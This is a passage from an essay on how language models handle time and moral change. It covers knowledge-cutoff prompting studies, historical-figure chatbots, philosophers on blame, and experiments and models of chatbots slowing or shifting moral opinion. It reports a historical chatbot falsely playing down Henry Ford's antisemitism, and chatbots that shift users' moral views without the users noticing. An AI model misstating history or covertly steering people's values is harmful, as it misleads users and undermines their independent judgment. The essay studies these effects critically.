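A cheaper approach is to tell a model that its knowledge ends in a certain year. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tried this on three large models with three kinds of questions and counted how often the answers changed as they should:

- For questions of fact, such as who is president or whether women may compete in Olympic shooting, the instruction worked in about 82.5% of cases.
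- For words that are new or have changed their meaning, such as "TikTok", it worked in about 70%.
- For questions that later events affect only indirectly, it worked in about 19.2%.

An example of the last kind is a question about the year of the Tokyo Olympics. A model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should answer 2020, because it should have no information about the pandemic that delayed the games to 2021. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to work out that the delay resulted from an event it should disregard. Models trained to reason at length did much better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 70% to 72% of cases, compared with 13% to 15% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers without such reasoning.

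In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) improved the prompt by having the model restate its cutoff, recall a relevant fact from before that date, and then answer. On the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4%. The researchers had filtered the questions, so these rates aren't comparable with the 19.2%. Asking GPT-4o only to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%. The researchers suspect that unguided reasoning brings up related facts from after the cutoff, although DeepSeek-R1's success indicates that reasoning can also help.

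The new prompt reduced leaks of later knowledge but didn't stop them all. Asai and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B whether certain wars, battles and other events had ever occurred, using prompts that set its knowledge cutoff at or before the year of each event. The model should always have answered no. It did so 72% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 89.5% of the time with the new one.

Neither study asked for moral judgments, which probably resemble the indirect questions. A model told that the year is 1936 can leave out the Civil Rights Act when a user asks about current law. But when a user asks about working wives, there is no specific later event to leave out, and the model's answer may still reflect decades of later argument. Talkie and other models trained only on old text largely avoid this problem because their training text predates that argument.

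### Chatbots that play historical figures

Apps that imitate dead people make this mixture of periods easy to miss because the model speaks in the first person. Historical Figures, an app from January 2023, offered conversations with more than 20,000 people, including Adolf Hitler, according to OECD's *AI Chatbot Sparks Outrage for Simulating Conversations with Hitler* (2023). Some of its characters appeared to regret crimes for which the real people never expressed remorse. Zane Cooper, a researcher who had taught history, told a reporter that it was as if they had all "hired the same PR consultants", as quoted by the history website Bunk.

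When Cooper asked the app's Henry Ford chatbot about antisemitism, it replied that this reputation was "based on a few isolated incidents". That was false, because Ford's newspaper had published a long series of antisemitic articles in the early 1920s. An apology was issued under Ford's name in 1927, so the chatbot could reasonably have expressed some regret.

Post-training is a likely cause. Developers train chatbots to avoid hateful statements and to distance themselves from atrocities, and this training still affects a chatbot when it plays someone who committed atrocities. The historical character then expresses present-day attitudes. A user might conclude that the perpetrators privately shared today's view of their crimes, which would make those crimes harder to understand.

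The app was listed under education, and each conversation began with a warning that the app might be inaccurate. The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* reports that Cooper still opposed using it in classrooms "in any form". Jewish organizations criticized the app for enabling the spread of hate, and a more faithful portrayal of Hitler would have made that problem worse. A third-person account with dated quotations avoids much of this conflict between portraying Hitler faithfully and spreading hate. It can report what Hitler wrote and add that he never recanted, which a character speaking as Hitler could not do.

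### Blame at a distance

Describing past people accurately doesn't settle how to judge them. The philosophical dispute is about whether an act was wrong and whether the person who did it deserves blame, two questions that are easy to confuse.

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams defended a "relativism of distance". He distinguished societies whose way of life is a real option for us from those whose way of life, such as a medieval samurai's, nobody could adopt today without self-deception. He argued that there is no point in calling the whole outlook of the second kind of society right or wrong, because we are not choosing between it and our own. He allowed a possible exception for justice, since people in very old societies also argued about whether their hierarchies were just. His view gives little reason to avoid judging Americans of 1936 who objected to working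 wives, since some people today still hold that belief and live by it.

Miranda Fricker applies the limit to blame instead of wrongness. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), she discusses the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, set in the 1950s, in which a father dismisses a young woman's correct suspicion as female intuition. Fricker argues that the father wrongs the woman, but that his society had not yet given him the means to recognize this prejudice, so blame would be out of place and a kind of disappointment would be more fitting. In a 2010 essay on Williams, she defends the general principle that people are not to blame for failing to act on moral ideas that were out of reach in their time.

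Other philosophers are less willing to excuse people in the past. In "Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance" (1994), Michele Moody-Adams argues that people who took part in practices such as slavery often chose not to know what they could and should have known, and that their culture didn't make them unable to question those practices. Elizabeth Harman goes further in "Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?" (2011), arguing that even a sincere false moral belief need not excuse someone who acts on it, because holding the belief can show too little concern for other people.

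Fricker and Moody-Adams disagree partly about how often people in the past could have reached the better view. Evidence about which arguments were circulating at the time is directly relevant to that question. It is less relevant to Harman's claim, under which some people would be responsible even if they had never met an opposing argument.

### One answer, two periods

Researchers have hardly tested how models assign blame across time, although a test would be simple. They could set the same act in 1836, 1936 and 2026, and ask a model to rate separately how wrong the act was and how much the person was to blame. If the model assigned less blame at earlier dates but rated the act equally wrong, its answers would fit Fricker's view. If both ratings stayed the same across dates, its answers would be closer to Harman's view. If it declined to judge only the 1836 case, they would be closer to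 Williams's.

A current chatbot will probably put a past act in context and hedge its verdict, though the evidence so far is only suggestive. Anthropic's guidelines favor balance on disputed moral questions, and GPT-5.5 often took no side in its trial answers. Even when Underwood and colleagues asked for an answer from 1914, up to 20% of some models' answers contained disclaimers, for example that something was not yet known in 1914.

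Context and a verdict can both fit in a short answer. Suppose a user asks whether an American school board was wrong to dismiss a teacher in 1936 because she had married, as many boards then did. An answer could read as follows (the wording is invented, and the 18% comes from Gallup's 1936 poll):

> Many Americans would have defended the decision at the time. Jobs were scarce, and a large majority disapproved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. By the standards of most Americans today, the dismissal was unfair because it treated her marriage as a reason to take away her work. The board could have known of this objection, since 18% of the public approved of working wives and arguments for that view were in print. Philosophers disagree about how much the opinion of the time excuses the board's decision.

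The first two sentences give the period's view, and the third gives today's standard without endorsing it, each with its date. A model that takes a position could write that the dismissal was unfair, and the rest of the answer would still be accurate.

The fourth sentence matters most for blame, and a model can easily get it wrong. An answer that said only that people in 1936 didn't know better would leave out the 18% and give the board an excuse the poll doesn't support. Temporal flattening, which researchers found in models' estimates of past surveys, would cause the opposite error. A model that put approval in 1936 at 45% would imply that the board had ignored nearly half the public, making its members seem more blameworthy than they were.

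## Whether models slow or stop moral change

A model's older values matter more if the people who consult it adopt them. Experiments have found that conversations with a chatbot can shift moral views for at least two weeks. Nobody has shown that chatbots have slowed moral change in a whole society, and a simple calculation suggests that they could stop it altogether only under unusual conditions.

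### Black Lives Matter and "value-lock"

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) made an early version of the argument that language models could slow moral change. Social movements challenge accepted views partly by introducing new words and ways of describing events. A model learns from text written before a movement succeeded, so products that depend on it may keep "older, less-inclusive understandings" in use while the movement is trying to replace them. The paper calls this risk "value-lock".

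Its example is Black Lives Matter, the American movement that grew after a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in August 2014. Twyman, Keegan and Shaw (2016), in *Black Lives Matter in Wikipedia*, measured how long editors took to create articles on 37 deaths connected with the movement. The average was 361 days for deaths before 2014, 107 days for deaths in 2014 and 51 days for later deaths. Part of this drop comes from the method, because the researchers collected their data in April 2016, when a death in 2015 could show a delay of 16 months at most. The article on Rekia Boyd, who died in 2012, took 1,133 days, and an equally late article on a death in 2015 would have been missing from the data.

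The movement also changed the coverage of earlier events. The article on Boyd's death in 2012 appeared in the same week of 2015 as the articles on Freddie Gray's death and the protests that followed in Baltimore. At the same time, many readers returned to the article on Michael Brown. A corpus that ended in 2014 would therefore lack the article on Boyd and the connections that editors later drew between the cases. Editors disputed some of those connections. One doubted that Oscar Grant's death in 2009 had inspired a movement that started four years later.

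Bender and colleagues add that a movement with little media attention may never enter the training data, and that news outlets tend to ignore peaceful protests in favor of dramatic or violent ones. Training on more recent text would not correct this, because the coverage is selective.

They also thought that even large companies probably could not afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. That prediction now looks wrong, since developers release new models several times a year. But a new model can still learn mostly from old text, as the dates of web corpora show, so frequent releases shorten the lag without removing it.

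### Evidence that returns to its source

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied a feedback loop that updating models could make worse. Users tell a model what they believe, the developer trains the next version on what they wrote, and that version repeats their beliefs back to them. Because the model seems to be an independent source, users become more confident, and the following version is trained on their more confident writing.

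The researchers described this loop mathematically, with a group of people trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and consults one shared model, which combines everyone's beliefs. "Trust" is the weight that one party gives to another's stated certainty, so a trust of 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as strong. The group settles on a false answer when

number of users × model's trust in users × users' trust in model > 1

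With 100 users and a trust of 0.12 in both directions, the product is 100 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44. A piece of evidence then gains 44% in weight each time it goes around the loop, and after ten rounds it counts 38 times as much as it should. With a trust of 0.08, the product is 0.64, and after ten rounds only about 1% of the extra weight remains. When the product is above the threshold of 1, the group becomes certain of whatever its earliest measurements suggested. People collect evidence at a steady rate, but their confidence grows exponentially, so new evidence has less and less effect on what they believe.

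Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each member of a large group less weight, so the threshold may be harder to cross with millions of users than it looks. The users in the model also never talk to each other. The unknown quantity has a fixed true value, so the mathematics describes a factual error better than a shift in moral opinion.

The researchers also simulated the loop in ordinary language. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, each started with an opinion from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy, presented as an authority, read and summarized all the opinions, and the hundred then revised their own. The four topics included population decline and the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on each topic converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds.

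Opinion on Ginsburg moved a long way before it settled, so the simulation doesn't show a model holding people to an old view. The simulated people received no new evidence or arguments from outside, although these normally drive moral change. The same small model played everyone, so its tendencies may also explain why they agreed so readily. Qiu and colleagues call for more realistic simulations that include new evidence.

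### Chat logs around model updates

For real-world evidence, the researchers used WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year, through a website offering free access. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, arranged them in a tree of increasingly general clusters, and had GPT-4o-mini pick out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

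Their main measure of diversity is 1 if the concepts in users' messages are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, a score of 0.5 would mean that the messages stay within a cluster of about a thousand.

If models narrow people's thinking, diversity should fall over time. The diversity of concepts related to values fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downward at all three of the website's switches to a new model version that the researchers could test, although other measures of diversity gave weaker or conflicting results for one switch. Among the most active 1% of users, updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

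Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and aren't yet certain why the drops occurred. A new version can change what people use a chatbot for without changing what they believe. They also assume that WildChat conversations are typical of how people use OpenAI's models. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found differences between WildChat users and users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and warns that results from WildChat may not hold for the average user. It cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which users' opening messages became more alike over time. Habit alone could therefore explain a gradual decline in diversity, but not a sudden change on the day of an update.

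Opinion can become less diverse because many people change their minds, as it did when a large majority of Americans came to approve of working wives. A drop in diversity therefore doesn't show that moral change has slowed. The chat logs also measure which subjects people raise, not which side they take. To test whether models slow moral change, researchers would have to track opinions on the same question over several years.

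### Whether a chatbot's advice changes moral views

The loop also depends on people adopting what a model tells them. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version argued from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person, and the other from overall consequences. Each dilemma involved a harmful act, which produced a better overall result in only half the cases.

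The researchers used the two halves to measure reluctance to do harm separately from attention to consequences. Someone who rejects 90% of the pointless harms and 50% of the useful ones scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for attention to consequences and 0.5 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.83 for reluctance to do harm. After the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in reluctance to do harm and by 0.98 in attention to consequences, in the directions their chatbots had argued for. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may simply have remembered their earlier conclusions.

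A second experiment, with 274 Americans, is more relevant to social change. After discussing the dilemmas, participants rated 11 new policies that their local government might adopt, on issues such as abortion, vaccination and gun ownership. People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot became more reluctant to do harm, and this reluctance was linked to a lower willingness to vote for all 11. The consequence-based chatbot had no such effect. Lyu and colleagues attribute the result to a preference for the status quo, since approving a new policy feels like taking responsibility for any harm it does.

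If they are right, a chatbot could slow change even if its answers reflected no outdated opinions. But several of the policies involved force or intrusion, including compulsory military service, government surveillance and harsher interrogation of terrorism suspects. Participants may have objected to the harm rather than the novelty. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that a policy is new and others that the same policy is long-established.

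In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot argued for leniency on acts rated above the middle of the nine-point scale and for strictness on acts rated below it. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of acts on which the chatbot had urged leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and 6.81 at the follow-up. The average for acts discussed with a neutral chatbot went from 5.58 to 5.55 and then 5.38.

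Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests they hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them. The persuasive chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, which is a weakness because unusually high or low ratings tend to move toward the middle on a second try anyway. The ratings for the neutral conversations started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this tendency as an explanation for the results.

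In both studies the researchers told the model which way to argue. Ordinary chatbots have no such instruction, but they can still shift opinions. In the voice conversations in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), participants' views changed more than those of a control group even when the model was not instructed to persuade. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 44% of participants said that talking to a model had changed their views on American political issues. Their answers shifted by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This average includes shifts in both directions and the random variation that appears whenever people answer a question twice.

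People can also adopt a model's position while writing with its help. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 participants, whose stated attitudes moved toward those in the assistant's suggested text. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Teng and colleagues note that the shift occurred even when participants were warned about the bias.

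These experiments show that a model can influence moral views, but none compared a model with older values to one with newer values. The trial with Talkie came closest, but it measured people's picture of the past, not their own moral opinions.

### The effect of a lag on the speed of change

A simplified calculation shows how such influence could add up. All its figures are invented for illustration. Suppose approval of some practice would rise by r = 1 point a year without models. Each year, people also move toward the model's position by a fraction k = 0.1 of the distance between them:

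yearly change = r + k × (model's position − public opinion)

If the developer regularly retrains the model, it follows public opinion at a distance of L years. When opinion rises at a steady speed v, the model is v × L points behind, so

v = r − k × v × L, which gives v = r / (1 + k × L)

Approval rises by 1 / 1.7 = 0.59 points a year when L = 7, the longest average lag among the four models tested against the World Values Survey. Change is slower but never stops, because the model keeps changing too.

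If the developer never updates the model, the backward pull grows as opinion moves away from the model. The pull equals the forward push when the distance reaches r / k = 10 points, and opinion stops there. The next table shows how much the outcome depends on the strength of the pull.

| Yearly pull (k) | Speed with a lag of 1 year | Speed with a lag of 7 years | Where opinion stops if the model never changes |
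|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 points a year | 0.93 points a year | 100 points beyond the model |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 10 points beyond |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 3.3 points beyond |

With k at 0.01, even a model that never changed would have hardly any effect, since approval can't rise by more than 100 points. No experiment has measured k, which depends on how often people consult models about moral questions and how long the effects last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of AI conversations on political attitudes remained after a month, so a lasting effect would probably require repeated conversations.

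A freeze would also be hard to notice at first. If public opinion initially matched the unchanging model and k were 0.1, approval would rise by 3.9 points in five years instead of 5. Gallup's polls on gay and lesbian relations could not detect a difference that small. After 20 years, approval would have risen by 8.6 points instead of 20.

Opinion would also stop changing if the push for change, r, fell to zero, even if the model were fully up to date. The policy experiment by Lyu and colleagues suggests one way a chatbot could weaken that push, by making people more reluctant to approve anything new.

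### When the pressure for change builds up

The calculation assumes that the push stays at one point a year however far opinion falls behind. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, make a different assumption. In their model, social conditions keep changing, and people's values move toward whatever fits those conditions, faster when the mismatch is greater. Each person also has an AI assistant that learns the person's values with a delay and pulls the person back toward them. The assistant therefore holds people to their own recent past instead of to the values of old books. If the conditions change at a steady speed, people's values trail them by

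delay = (a + u) / (u × w)

where a is the strength of the assistant's pull, u is how quickly it updates and w is how quickly people adapt. With the researchers' standard settings (a = 0.1, u = 0.1, w = 0.05), the delay is 40 time steps, compared with 20 without an assistant. An assistant that updated five times as fast would reduce it to 24. In every case, people's values eventually change as fast as the conditions do.

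Under these assumptions, values would keep changing even if the assistant never updated. Setting u to zero in the equations leaves values moving at w / (a + w), or a third, of the speed of the conditions. The distance between values and conditions keeps growing, and so does the pressure to adapt.

Which assumption is more realistic depends on the moral question. Disapproval of working wives may have become harder to maintain as more families came to rely on two incomes, so the pressure for change would have grown. The treatment of farm animals might be different, because people can hold an old view of it for decades with little effect on their own lives.

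Tomašev and colleagues also consider institutions that follow public opinion, such as legislatures and schools. When people's values lag, these institutions lag too, which gives people less to adapt to. The researchers call this "double stagnation". If institutions respond to opinion at the same rate as people adapt, then with the standard settings the whole society would change at a third of the speed of the outside forces driving it, compared with half without assistants. Change would still continue as long as those forces did.

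These results come from equations and simulations with settings the researchers chose, not from data. The model also treats the values that best fit current conditions as the most useful ones to hold. The researchers say this is not an ethical claim, and that resisting social change can sometimes be a moral duty.

### Models ahead of opinion

All of these calculations start with a model behind public opinion. If a model instead stayed 5 points ahead, the invented one-point yearly rise would become 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 points. Post-training could produce such a model on subjects where developers and raters adopt a view before most people do. If its developer then stopped updating it, the model would speed up moral change until opinion caught up with it, then slow that change until opinion stopped 10 points beyond it.

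Models can also move people away from widely accepted views. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 participants judged moral dilemmas after seeing answers that contradicted generally accepted norms. An AI model that explained its choices swayed them about as much as a human majority did.

Reformers can use models to find arguments, translate leaflets or answer objections. In the invented example, if this raised the push from 1 to 1.7 points a year, it would cancel the effect of a seven-year lag. But their opponents can use the same tools, so the net effect is unclear.

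People also differ in how they respond to a model. The calculation assumes that those furthest from the model's position move most. *The AI's Poker Face* partly supports this, finding that a model with no instruction to persuade had a stronger effect on people who initially disagreed with it. But *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, suggests that people with extreme views may become more entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that distrust can also weaken a model's influence. A model that sounded noticeably old-fashioned might lose influence for a similar reason.

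A lag also slows change whichever way opinion is moving. A widely used model that reflected American opinion in 2022 would have tended to slow the later fall in acceptance of gay and lesbian relations, just as one that reflected opinion in 2001 would have tended to slow the earlier rise.

### Opinions that models write for people

Machine-written text that enters the next model's training data can add to the lag, and some of it appears under people's own names. In an experiment reported in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals. An AI model then wrote a paragraph for each view, which the participants could edit until it expressed their opinion. They changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in minor ways.

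In some cases the model received only a number from 0 to 100 showing how much the person agreed with the proposal, so it supplied all the reasons itself. Even then, participants left at least 70% of the paragraphs unchanged. Such a paragraph can combine an opinion someone holds in 2026 with arguments from much older text, and a later model trained on it will learn both.

The added delay can be estimated. Suppose a developer trains a new model every T years, and a fraction m of the text on some moral question comes from the previous model. The rest comes from people and reflects current opinion. If opinion moves at a steady speed, the model trails it by

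added lag = m × T / (1 − m)

With a new model every year, the added lag is about six weeks if m is 10%, as in the July 2026 web crawl, and about six and a half months if m is 35%, as among dated pages published since ChatGPT's release. Adding six and a half months to a seven-year lag would slow the change in the earlier example only slightly, from 0.59 to 0.57 points a year. But the added lag rises steeply as the share of machine-written text grows, and would reach nine years at 90%.

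This estimate assumes that models repeat the values they learned from their training data. Post-training can change those values, and text the model then writes will reflect the change. If a developer revised its guidelines in 2026, text from its models could spread the new norm to other companies' training data before most people had adopted it. Machine-written text would then shorten the lag on that subject, or put later models ahead of the public.
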